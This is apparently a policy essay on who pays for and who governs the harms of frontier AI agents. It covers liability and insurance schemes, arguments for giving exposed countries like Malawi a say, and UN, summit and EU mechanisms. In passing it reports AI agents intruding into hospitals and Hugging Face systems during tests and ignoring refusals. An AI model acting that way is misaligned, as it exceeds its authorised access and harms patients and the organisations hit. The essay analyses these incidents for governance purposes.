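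Private insurers have begun to cover some AI losses, including those from chatbots' mistakes. Insurance works well when victims are easy to identify and damage is easy to measure, as in many intrusions. It is much less suitable for a worldwide failure, because every insurer would face claims at the same time.

The Commission's principles are the closest to a ready-made plan for AI. Pemmaraju recalls that an earlier rapporteur wanted host states to be strictly liable, meaning they would pay without proof of fault. Others objected that the activities were lawful, so he moved this liability to the operator. Under the final text (Centre for International Law, *2006 Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss*, 2006), each host state should require operators to carry insurance and, where appropriate, to set up an industry fund. If the money runs out, the state should make sure more is available.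 Victims abroad should have remedies in the host state at least as good as those of its own residents.

The International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) are not binding, and the Commission does not claim in its commentary that they reflect customary law. Like the Commission's articles on prevention, they cover only harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences.

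### An intrusion under the 2006 principles

Suppose the developer had been running the agent itself, in a test in California. The agent disables 30 hospitals in several African countries, patients die, and the losses total $300 million. Suppose also that the United States has put the principles into law and requires $50 million of insurance and an industry fund of $150 million. All these figures are invented.

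The rules arguably apply. Deaths and injuries count as damage, and the stopped machines are a plausible physical consequence, though a developer's lawyers would probably contest this. During a test, the operator is clearly the developer, because the principles define the operator as whoever is in command or control when the incident occurs.

The hospitals and patients would have to prove that the developer's agent caused their losses, but not that the developer had been careless. To prove this they would need the agent's logs. Under the principles, states should guarantee access to the relevant information, so an American court should be able to order the developer to hand over the logs. The insurer would pay $50 million and the fund $150 million, leaving $100 million for the US government to cover. If it refused, victims would recover two thirds of their losses on average.

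The original example is harder, because the Singaporean supplier was running the agent. A court might treat the supplier as the operator, and the hospital would then depend on a small company's insurance. The Commission's commentary allows a law to name someone else who directs or supervises the activity and benefits from it. A legislature could therefore make the developer of a frontier agent pay first and let it recover the money from the careless customer. This would also address Germany and Austria's objection during the drafting of the Paris Convention that making the operator pay for everything lets negligent people escape liability.

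Australia would probably receive no compensation for the Medicare intrusion under these rules, because the principles cover only significant damage. For cases like that, a fixed penalty for late notice would be more useful than a compensation scheme.

### Would strict liability favour large firms?

A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can pay a large claim or insurance premium, but either could bankrupt a start-up. Tran adds that smaller companies in poorer countries may be unable to bear risks that originate in someone else's model. If every business that adapted a frontier model needed €700 million of cover, as reactor operators do under the Paris Convention, only a few very large companies would remain.

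This is a good argument against making every company in the chain strictly liable, but a much less convincing one against making the frontier developer liable, because hardly any small firms train frontier models. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered into computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in eleven months. A company that can make such commitments can presumably afford insurance. But the commitments are also a kind of debt and could leave less for victims if the company failed, so there is reason to require the insurance in advance.

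Without compulsory insurance, strict liability can favour small firms that take large risks. A start-up with $5 million cannot lose more than that, whether its agent does $10 million or $10 billion of damage, so it has little financial reason to prevent the larger loss. Premiums should therefore depend on what a model can do and how widely people use it. A small company with a harmless product would then pay very little.

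A cap on liability helps developers of every size, but somebody else has to bear the losses above it. Victims would bear them unless there were a public or industry fund, and a public fund would shift them to taxpayers. Tran reports that few scholars support schemes that states underwrite entirely, unless governments are closely involved in the risky activity or benefit directly from it. The host state's taxpayers seem a fairer choice than Malawi's, since they gain more from the industry.

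### Developers cannot foresee every use

Developers also object that they would have to pay for uses they could not have predicted. No developer could have known that a supplier in Singapore would send an agent to get the price of dressings, but a firm can know roughly what kinds of harm are likely without predicting each case. Motor insurers set premiums without knowing who will crash next year. After the intrusions of 2026, developers know that agents sometimes ignore refusals and that customers sometimes remove safeguards.

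AI insurers have far fewer past cases to learn from than motor insurers, and each new model may behave differently, so premiums could be badly wrong for years. This is a reason to start with modest compulsory cover and a joint fund, and to adjust both as claims arrive.

The objection is stronger for crimes. If a gang uses a model to attack a hospital despite good safeguards, making the developer pay might do little to improve safety. The payment would compensate the hospital, but the developer would pass the cost on to its customers, including clinics in poor countries. Having to pay could also lead the developer to refuse customers in places where it finds fraud hard to detect.

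A reasonable compromise would be to make developers strictly liable for their own tests and for agents that go beyond what the customer asked. When criminals misuse a model, the law could presume the developer was careless unless the developer shows that its safeguards were adequate. Tran notes that several reforms and proposals already shift the burden of proof this way. This would help a Malawian hospital considerably, because it could never find out by itself how the developer had tested the model.

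Published weights need different treatment because developers do not control the copies. Strict liability for everything people do with those copies would probably end open publication, which would also harm researchers and businesses in poorer countries that cannot afford the alternatives. A court could instead ask whether the developer, before publishing the model, properly tested it for serious dangers and checked how easily someone could remove the safeguards.

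## Why include everyone exposed to the risk, and what speaks against it?

Insurance and liability rules could compensate a hospital in Malawi after an attack, but they would not give its staff or patients a say in the tests and releases that put them at risk. If secure software would protect them as well as a say would, it is not obvious that they need a say. There are four arguments that they still do, and these arguments support different grades of standing.

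*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the procedures for making rules from the outcomes those rules produce. The arguments from justification and domination are about procedure, while those from knowledge and compliance are about outcomes and so would fail if a closed group of experts reliably produced better outcomes.

### A justification people could accept

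- It is wrong to impose a serious risk on people without a justification they could reasonably accept.
- Some tests and releases of frontier models impose a serious risk on people abroad.
- Therefore whoever runs or permits them owes people abroad such a justification.

The first premise comes from contractualism, a moral theory that T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). "Could reasonably accept" is a weaker condition than "do accept". If everyone had to consent, one person could stop all air travel by refusing, because any aircraft might crash into her home. People on the ground can reasonably accept air travel because strict rules keep the danger tiny and most of them benefit from it.

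In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei makes the same comparison. He wants qualified third parties to test the most powerful models for four kinds of danger, and governments to have the power to block or reverse a release. These measures would provide part of a justification, but a patient in Malawi could still ask what she gains from a model she will never use, and whether the testers considered hospitals like hers.

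The strength of her complaint depends on when we assess it. In the example of the three groups, each of the 100 million people in group C faced a 5 in 10,000 risk of serious loss. Suppose the release also gave each of them a 10 in 10,000 chance of receiving a life-saving drug. Before the release, each could reasonably accept the bargain. Afterwards, about 50,000 people would have suffered a serious loss, and most of them would have received nothing in return. Contractualists disagree about whether to assess complaints before or after the outcome is known. Assessing them beforehand seems better suited to a release decision, since nobody yet knows who will lose, but it helps the developer's case only if the benefits reach group C.

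Without consulting anyone, a developer could in principle work out which risks people could reasonably reject. The argument therefore supports a claim to be told the reasons for a decision and some claim to compensation, because insurance makes a risk easier to accept. It supports a claim to be heard only if developers are poor judges of what the people exposed could accept, which is very plausible when engineers in California are judging for a patient in Malawi. It does not support a claim to a vote, since a majority can approve a risk that the minority could reasonably reject.

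### Power that nobody checks

The philosopher Philip Pettit asks us to imagine a slave whose master is kind and never interferes with him. The slave is still unfree, because the master could change his mind tomorrow. Applied to frontier AI, the argument is:

- Being at the mercy of another's unchecked choice wrongs a person, even if no harm follows.
- Developers and host states can seriously affect people abroad, who have no check on that power.
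- Therefore these people suffer a wrong already, and will until they have a check.

The argument fits the withdrawal of models well. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) describes one such case, the American order of 12 June. Most foreign users regained access to Anthropic's models within weeks, but they still depended on the US government's goodwill. The argument fits misuse less well, because a developer can make a criminal's attack on a hospital more or less likely but does not choose whether it happens.

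An American regulator could restrain the developer, but it would answer to Americans, so the patient in Malawi would be at the regulator's mercy. A hearing would not help much either if the developer could ignore it. The argument therefore supports more than a hearing, though not necessarily a vote, since a state with one vote in 193 can lose on everything that matters to it. Pettit emphasizes people's ability to contest decisions, and the right to ask an independent body to stop a dangerous test might protect Malawi better than a seat would.

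A check on a company's power must also address whether the company should have that power. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, discusses Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. Abiri argues that such procedures can make a company's rule less arbitrary but cannot justify its power to rule. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised would have the same limitation.

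### What exposed people know

- Decisions about risk go better when the people making them know which harms are likely.
- People exposed to a risk know of some harms that developers miss.
- Therefore developers and governments should hear from them before deciding.

People exposed to a risk can know things that a developer wouldn't learn from testing a model's hacking skills, such as how long a rural hospital can run on paper records. Victims also learn things from an attack. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, suggested to the UN Security Council that companies should have to share full agent traces, the records of what an agent did at each step. His proposal, reported in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), goes further than the incident reports that most governments are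 considering.

But people exposed to a risk don't always know much about it. Services Australia did not notice an intruder in its systems. A nurse may know her ward very well but have no idea what a new model can do, so she needs some information about the model before she can comment usefully on it. The argument therefore supports informing the people exposed as well as hearing from them.

Nurses' knowledge is not a reason to give them a vote, because a developer could get the same knowledge by paying them for advice. The main difficulty is that the developer could ignore inconvenient advice, and nurses who expect this won't bother to give any. Requiring the developer to reply to the advice in writing would solve part of the problem.

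### Rules that other states will follow

- Rules for frontier AI fail if enough states evade or resist them.
- States are more likely to evade or resist rules they had no part in making.
- Therefore effective rules require the participation of the states whose cooperation matters.

Abiri cites research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people obey authorities partly because they regard the authorities' procedures as proper, not only because the results suit them. Tyler studied individuals, so his research supports a claim about governments only by analogy.

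Governments may care more about advantage than about having a say. Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah, who writes about African development, says in Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* that Beijing has strategic reasons to resist rules shaped elsewhere. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests that access to frontier systems and their benefits could persuade states to participate. If that works, giving states a say is only one way to secure their cooperation.

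The conclusion also covers fewer states than the other arguments do. Malawi trains no frontier models, so it could hardly break a rule about training them. It could refuse to hand over a hacker or the records from a rented server, but this would be a nuisance and would not wreck the system, as China could. The argument gives states that can obstruct the rules the strongest claim to a share in the decision, which implies that a country can earn a seat by becoming more dangerous. These states are often not the ones most exposed to the risk.

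### The case at the United Nations in September 2026

The UN General Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman of Bangladesh, said 128 delegations raised AI at the Assembly's annual debate, up from five delegations four years earlier. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) gives the figure as 128 of 194 statements, about two-thirds. Anews' *60% of leaders mention AI at UN General Assembly speech* (2026) reports another tally of 122 countries.

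Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026) reports that Rahman also said more delegations discussed AI than climate change. This is doubtful, because his spokesperson said a day later that nearly three-quarters of speakers had raised climate. Geo News' *Six big takeaways from a turbulent week of UN diplomacy* (2026) says AI largely pushed climate aside. That may be true of the headlines and the meetings, but apparently not of the speeches.

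Some delegations asked for a say in governing AI, as The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) describes. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries should not be "mere recipients of standards and norms" that they had not adequately helped to shape. This is close to the argument from domination, since her objection would apply even if the standards were good. But delegations that mention AI are not necessarily demanding a say in its governance, and poorer countries also want its benefits. The International Monetary Fund estimates that AI could add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over a decade in the right circumstances.

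John Briceño, the prime minister of Belize, said that AI could improve public services if it was governed well, but that bad governance could widen inequality, put people out of work and leave poorer countries relying on other people's technology and rules. In Rahman's summary, many of the speeches were about who designs AI, who benefits, who bears the risks and who is accountable for harm.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres described AI and climate change as part of one story about who has power and who does not. He said developing nations should have an equal voice on both. He also asked for a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight", according to The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’*.

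Climate change is a fair comparison for who causes the risk and who bears it, but its history is less encouraging about what a voice in negotiations achieves. Every country has been able to take part in the UN climate talks since the 1990s, and global emissions have risen for most of that time. Nearly every country emits greenhouse gases, whereas very few train frontier models, so an effective agreement on training would need fewer signatures. This helps the case for a small group.

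President Trump had already called the risks of AI a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". He told the Assembly that the people who now say AI will kill everyone are the same people who said global warming would do so within 12 years. Climate scientists did not predict that, and even if they were the same people, they could be right about AI. Trump also rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, which raises a more serious objection, because someone can believe that the dangers are real and still expect a global body to handle them badly.

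Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made this case to the Security Council the next day. He urged governments to develop their own expertise and institutions and to cooperate by sharing best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). He had rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" a year earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, so the intrusions of 2026 did not change the American position. His advice may suit Britain, which has a respected institute for testing models, but it is much less useful to Belize, which cannot make an American developer open its models to inspection.

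The developers were less hostile to outside influence than their own government was. Altman told the council that AI could not be democratic if labs in San Francisco made the most important decisions alone. He wanted governments accountable to their people to shape those decisions. That would not settle how much say a government without a frontier developer should have.

### Can 193 governments act in time?

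One argument against including every government is that the resulting body may act too slowly. In his essay, Amodei fears that in the years Congress can take to pass a law, AI could go from an amusing toy to something like a country of geniuses in a data centre. If one legislature is too slow, a body of 193 governments seems to have little hope of keeping up. The UN Security Council first met on the risks of AI in 2023, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, and three years later its members were still listening to briefings.

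Agreement among many governments is even harder to reach when the rules require unanimity. Suppose each government has a 1 in 100 chance of refusing a proposal, independently of the others. Twenty governments would all agree 82% of the time, but 193 would all agree only 14% of the time. In reality governments bargain and follow one another, so these figures only illustrate the problem. Voting by a two-thirds majority would remove most of it, but outvoted governments might ignore the result.

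A universal body doesn't have to decide everything, though. Speed matters most in decisions about particular releases and incidents. In aviation, nearly all states agree on common standards through a UN agency, and national authorities ground unsafe aircraft. A similar division could work for AI. Governments might take two years to agree on which incidents a developer must report and to whom, but after that a warning could go out within minutes.

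Small groups can be slow too. The European Commission and Anthropic, for example, took more than three months to settle one agency's access to Mythos. Slowness is therefore a very strong objection to a worldwide vote on each model, but a weak one to permanent rules about who receives a warning or how an excluded state can appeal.

### Governments that do not speak for their people

Giving a government a seat may not help the people it rules. A dictator could use his country's seat to obtain surveillance tools, and an elected government could trade its vote for a data centre. The arguments from justification and knowledge are about people exposed to a risk, and much more argument is needed to support a seat for whoever controls their government. Even the speakers at the General Assembly were unrepresentative, since only about 14% were women.

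Leaving the government out does not give its people a voice either, because decisions about the patient in Malawi would rest with American officials and managers, whom she cannot vote out. Tallberg and colleagues mention open consultation as a direct way to include the public, and suggest involving international NGOs and movements that speak for marginalised groups. Warnings can go straight to hospitals and network operators as well as to the ministry.

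These measures are only a partial answer. Some governments would punish citizens who gave evidence to a foreign body, and giving such governments a seat could strengthen them. It seems best to share warnings generously, since they help people under any government, and to be more cautious about granting votes. When states allocate votes, they should give some weight to a government's record of representing its people, although they will be tempted to judge their allies leniently.

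### Hostile governments and dangerous secrets

Authoritarian states could use a universal body to delay rules they dislike, or to approve rules that help them control speech. Their inspectors could spy on developers. If decisions required unanimity, any one of these states could demand a concession on an unrelated matter before agreeing to anything.

These dangers are real, but democracies can obstruct governance too. In September 2026 China's ambassador called for stronger regulatory frameworks and emergency mechanisms, while the United States opposed a global regulator. China may have risked little by offering its support, because it could expect the United States to refuse. Still, the American refusal was the most important one that month, and limiting membership to democracies would not have avoided it.

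The nuclear precedent is mixed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) covered rivals as well as friends. Iraq was a member of the treaty in the 1980s but ran a secret weapons programme. North Korea also joined and cheated. Its membership did not stop its weapons programme, but it gave other governments an early warning in 1992, when inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium.

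Secrecy limits what any affected party can receive. Ho and colleagues note that general-purpose AI can serve both peaceful and harmful ends, which might prevent an international body from distributing it widely. The problem is worst in biology, because a method for making a virus more deadly may stay dangerous for decades, whereas engineers can usually publish a software flaw safely once everyone has installed the fix.

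Even checking compliance can leak sensitive information. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty to postpone AI systems far more capable than humans. It acknowledges this risk but argues that the treaty is still worth having because a race towards such systems would be more dangerous.

When details are dangerous to share, an affected state has a weaker claim to be told everything, because it can usually do without those details if independent inspectors check what the developer withholds. But a state that sees only a summary has to trust the inspectors, which gives it a stronger claim to a share in choosing them.

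### Could a few states do it alone?

An agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly all frontier development, and the two could negotiate it without waiting for 191 other governments. It would probably do more to reduce the risk of a worldwide failure of control than a universal treaty that both refused to sign, and it would make people in countries such as Malawi safer even though nobody had consulted them.

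Some American officials also seem to regard China as the only other state that matters. According to the Center for American Progress (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Later that month the American and Chinese governments moved towards a system for notifying each other of AI incidents. According to Arab News, it would cover incidents that rise to the level of national security. An intrusion into a health statistics portal in Canberra might not qualify, and the two governments have little reason to notify each other about an incident at a hospital in Malawi.

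The small group's control may also shrink. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level falls about tenfold every two years. If that continued, a model that cost $1 billion in computing to train would cost $10 million four years later, which many more countries and companies could afford. More advanced models would exist by then, but the older model would still be just as dangerous to a hospital that had not improved its defences.

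Whether a small group's strict rules reduce risk more than a weaker universal agreement depends on how much of the total risk comes from the group's members. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the strict rules would remove 80% of the risk from members' systems, while the universal agreement would remove only 40% of the risk from everyone's because so many states had to accept it. If members' systems account for 75% of the total risk, the small group's rules remove 60% of it, which is clearly better than 40%. If the members' share is 40%, their rules remove only 32%, and the universal agreement is better. The two are equal when the share is 50%. The small group could also combine its strict rules with a universal minimum, which would usually be better than either alone.

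None of this answers the argument from domination. Two host states that coordinate their decisions have at least as much power over everyone else as two that compete, and outsiders can no longer turn to one when the other refuses them.

### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Amodei published his essay on 11 June 2026. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, an article for the Toda Peace Institute, Ryan (2026) describes the essay's international proposal as a coalition that would coordinate regulation, share advanced chips among trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access, with universal participation coming later. In Ryan's account, developing countries appear only once, as recipients of benefits the coalition might distribute.

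There is a good case for such a coalition. Its members have courts and newspapers that can expose a government's false claims about its own developers. They trust each other more than they trust Beijing, so they could share test results sooner. They also control advanced chips, and could offer access to countries that accepted the rules. Anthropic has long held a related view. In its statement on the Paris AI summit, the company said the need for democracies to keep the lead should be central to the next summit.

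Ryan welcomes Amodei's support for binding rules but thinks a closed group will struggle with verification and legitimacy. Inspectors need access to the places where the risks are, including some countries the coalition would exclude. Those countries are unlikely to obey rules they had no part in shaping. He adds that democracies weaken their claim to make rules when they exclude the people who must live with those rules. Many developing countries are among the most exposed, with weak cyber defences, health systems that cannot absorb many extra patients, and economies that depend on a few digital platforms.

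He is most convincing about China, which a coalition would need to inspect but couldn't. The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a response to earlier writing by Amodei, describes a related danger. Measures one country considers defensive can look aggressive to another, and both may end up in an arms race neither wanted. A coalition formed to stay ahead of China could make China less willing to accept limits.

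Verification is a weaker reason to include Malawi or Belize, because neither has a frontier laboratory to inspect. The case for including them depends more on justification, domination and what they know. Ryan's comparison with nuclear weapons also supports his argument less than he wants. Nearly every state has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it is a precedent for including almost everyone, but on very unequal terms. It lets five members keep nuclear weapons and forbids the rest to acquire any.

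Ryan proposes giving the most exposed states a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting. He would also give a body with broader legitimacy than any one coalition the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and, where necessary, restrict them. The United States would almost certainly refuse to accept that authority at present. But exposed states could help write testing standards without any transfer of authority, and developers could adopt the standards voluntarily.

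By September, Amodei was asking the Security Council for something broader than Ryan had found in his essay. According to Xinhua, he proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed common testing standards and a system for reporting serious incidents. These proposals are compatible with a coalition that shares chips among its members. The remaining disagreement is mainly about who would write the common standards and whether excluded states could change them.

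Membership in a coalition might also protect democracies less than they expect. The American order against Anthropic came one day after the essay and made no exception for allies. A coalition would have helped those allies only if it had bound the United States.

### Do small clubs open up?

Supporters of a coalition can say that it would begin with a few states and grow. A good test of this is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and which Ho and colleagues list among the models for an AI governance body. The G7 founded it in 1989 with 16 members, who agreed on forty recommendations within a year. In 2000 it published a list of 15 "non-cooperative" countries and territories, none of them members, and told banks to take special care when dealing with them.

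Most of the listed places changed their laws. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to the standards, but the Task Force has only about 40 members. South Africa has long been the only African country among them. Malawi belongs to an affiliated regional body, which gives it some contact with the discussions but much less influence over the result. Russia, by contrast, was on the list in 2000 and became a full member three years later.

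This history counts against the argument from compliance, because states that had no part in writing the rules adopted them anyway when their access to foreign banks was at stake. But some passed the required laws and then enforced them poorly, as the argument would lead us to expect. The history also counts against the hope that a small club will gradually include everyone, because relatively few countries gained the power to write the rules even as almost all took on the duty to follow them.

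The Montreal Protocol on gases that damage the ozone layer was more successful. Some two dozen countries and the European Community signed it in 1987. China and India stayed out at first, and expected to build so many refrigerators that their emissions could have undone much of the others' work. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes, and gave those countries half the seats on the committee that runs it. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every UN member eventually joined.

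The founders of the Montreal Protocol shared power because they needed the outsiders, whereas the founders of the Task Force did not need Malawi. A coalition on frontier AI probably would not need states like Malawi either, so its founding agreement would have to guarantee terms that those states might never have the bargaining power to win, such as a date for admitting new members and seats for exposed states on the committee that sets the tests. Exposed states would do best to ask for these terms while the coalition is still looking for support, because once it controls access to the best models, they may have to follow its rules even if they are not members.

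## What say do existing and proposed international bodies give affected parties?

No coalition has yet offered exposed states such terms, so they depend on existing bodies. Almost every government can now speak in at least one of these, but none gives a country the right to know about a dangerous test in California, let alone to stop it.

### From 118 outsiders to a seat for everyone

In the 2024 UN count that Chesterman cites, 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none of seven AI initiatives outside the UN, which included the OECD's AI principles and the declaration from the first AI summit. A press release quoted in IISD's *Secretary-General’s Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity* warned that the effects of AI "risk being imposed on most people without their having any say". A year later, ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* still put the number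 of countries without a meaningful voice at over 100.

More than 90 countries signed the declaration of the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, according to *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026). Only 75 UN members had joined any of the seven initiatives in 2024, so at least 15 or so of the signatories must have belonged to none of them at that time.

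The UN made the larger change in August 2025, when the General Assembly created the scientific panel, whose first report appeared in July 2026, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting open to all 193 members. The Dialogue first met in Geneva, also in July 2026. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page counts delegations from 163 countries, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 170. Even on the lower figure, about 88 of the 118 outsiders must have sent delegations.

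The table compares the main bodies, using the four grades of standing.

| Body and founding text | Who belongs | Who sets the agenda | Standing of members | Standing of non-members | Are developers bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue (General Assembly resolution, 2025) | All UN members | Two co-chairs, one from a developing country | To be heard | Companies and civil society can speak | No |
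| UN scientific panel (same resolution) | 40 experts, serving personally | The panel, within its mandate | Experts share in writing the reports | Governments are told the findings and can comment | No |
| AI summits (a new declaration each time) | Countries the host invites | The host government | To be heard | Civil society has a limited hearing, absent states none | Only by voluntary promises |
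| Council of Europe convention (2024) | States that ratify it | The parties | To share in decisions about the treaty | None | Only through national law |
| Network of AI safety institutes (Seoul statement, 2024) | Ten founding members | The members | To be told results and share in designing tests | They can read what the network publishes | No |
| US–China dialogue (separate announcements, 2026) | Two governments | The same two | To be told of serious incidents, and heard | None | No |

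### A hearing at the UN

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the resolution that established both UN bodies, limits them to civilian AI and lets the Dialogue meet for up to two days a year. The Assembly's president appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, who choose the Dialogue's main topics and write its summary. El Salvador and Estonia held the posts in 2026. South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, a country of about 50,000 people, hold them for 2027. Setting the agenda gives the co-chairs real power, and no other body in the table reserves half of that role for developing countries.

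EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) claims that developing countries take part "with full standing to shape outcomes". They do have the same rights in the meeting as other participants, but the outcome was a summary by two ambassadors, so there was no decision for anyone to take part in.

It is harder to say whether the hearing changed anything. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than 1,500 written submissions came in beforehand, over half of them from Asia and Africa. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw views converging, and capacity is prominent in two of them. The other two are human rights, especially children's,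 and the need for cooperation. Civil society groups had asked for red lines, such as a ban on AI that enhances biological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, but none of the four areas includes a red line. The co-chairs' list therefore reflects the governments' first priority more than other groups', as one would expect in a body of governments.

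Aneja and Gupta criticise the absence of the United States from the Dialogue. This slightly overstates the case, because *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that a White House adviser spoke there. Aneja and Gupta's more serious complaint is that the Dialogue has no authority to turn talk into enforceable commitments, which better American attendance would not fix.

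The new co-chairs must try to negotiate "common understandings" on priorities before September 2027, when the General Assembly may decide whether the Dialogue and the panel continue. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) notes that governments still disagree about the scope, priorities and institutional form of AI governance. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that Guterres urged countries in late November to set up safeguards within a year. His term ends in December, so his successor will have to press them to meet that deadline.

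The scientific panel mainly gives governments information. Its 40 members include no more than two of any nationality, and the General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which voted against the appointments along with Paraguay, called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The vote shows that the United States cannot veto a new body in the Assembly, which matters for later proposals.

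By November the panel had published its preliminary report and started on shorter thematic briefs, with a full report due in 2027. Its mandate rules out prescriptive reports. The co-chairs also declined to recommend policies, saying this would politicise the evidence, which seems wise when the United States already objects to the panel's existence. The mandate also limits the panel to assessing existing research, with no power to demand a developer's logs. This limit harms affected parties more, because the panel's reports will tend to repeat the gaps in research on African harms that Orembo describes.

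### Summits, a treaty and a testing network

Britain hosted the first AI summit in 2023, and Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. The host draws up the guest list and leads on the agenda. Hickok and colleagues point out that the summits have no secretariat, no settled way of choosing the next host, and no system for checking whether anyone kept the promises made at the last one. In New Delhi, civil society groups held many sessions but could not attend on the day the Indian prime minister addressed heads of state and executives. India put access to AI and local innovation at the centre of its summit, but Switzerland, the next host, may choose different priorities.

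The summits' main result for developers is the set of safety commitments that 16 companies made in Seoul in 2024. Like the White House accord, these commitments are voluntary.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has gone further. Its convention is the first legally binding international treaty on AI, and Britain, the EU and the United States signed it in September 2024, as ITPro's *New international AI treaty is a "welcomed step" to improving safety* reports. States that ratify the convention must provide remedies when AI systems violate human rights, and they take part in a conference that oversees the treaty. But each state can choose how it deals with private companies. The treaty exempts national security, as well as research before release unless the testing could interfere with human rights. The treaty might therefore still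 apply to an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers during a test. But a hospital in Malawi would gain little, because the treaty has no court of its own and Malawi could join only if all the existing parties agreed to invite it.

The network of AI safety institutes is the most practical of these bodies. Kenya was the only African country among its ten founding members. In one joint exercise, the institutes tested models' safeguards in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu. That exercise came closer to Orembo's concerns than most capability tests do. However, the institutes can examine only what developers show them. Tanner and colleagues report that the American institute has testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These agreements give Kenya no access.

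Nothing announced so far would entitle other countries to hear about the incidents that the US and China report to each other in their AI dialogue. The US calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios, while China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to the Express Tribune. The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November.

The Chinese and American governments are also recruiting allies. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in July to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals, has 24 signatories. Policy specialists at a meeting held by Tanner and colleagues doubted that either had much to offer yet. They noted that few African countries had joined the Chinese body, and that many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep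 access to American models. A country that both sides want could ask for something in return for joining, such as a promise to notify it when an agent enters its systems.

Companies often have better access to international bodies than the states exposed to the risks. In June, France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other firms to a working lunch with the G7's leaders. It also invited five partner countries, including Kenya and Egypt, but most governments had no similar opportunity.

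### Access to a large market

The EU gets more from developers than any of these bodies because it can threaten their sales. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

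Other countries benefit from the EU AI Act in a few ways. A developer that repairs a model for Europe will often sell the repaired version everywhere, because maintaining two versions is expensive. People abroad can read whatever the developer publishes to comply. The Act also allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a suitable confidentiality agreement. Malawi could ask for one, but the Commission would not have to agree, and European officials have no duty to look for dangers that mainly affect Malawians.

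The EU's power is also limited, because a developer can keep a model out of Europe, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024. The American order of June 2026 showed that Europe can also lose access to a model whatever its own regulators want.

A small market cannot copy the EU because a developer would lose little by being excluded from it. In an invented example, a developer earns $10 billion a year in the EU and $2 million in Malawi, and complying with inspections in either market costs $20 million a year. The developer would comply in the EU, where leaving would cost 500 times as much as complying, but it would leave Malawi, where leaving would cost only a tenth as much. Malawian clinics would then lose the model, while a criminal in another country could still use it against them. A country's leverage depends on how much it buys and its exposure depends largely on how weak its defences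 are, so the most exposed countries often have the least leverage.

Even a country with a fairly large market can fail to get companies to comply by putting conditions on access to it. When Italy's privacy regulator acted against ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI withdrew it there, made changes and restored it in about a month. But when Canada passed a law that year to make platforms pay for news, Meta removed news from its services there. Australia's proposed standards also rely on access to its market, so companies could respond in either way.

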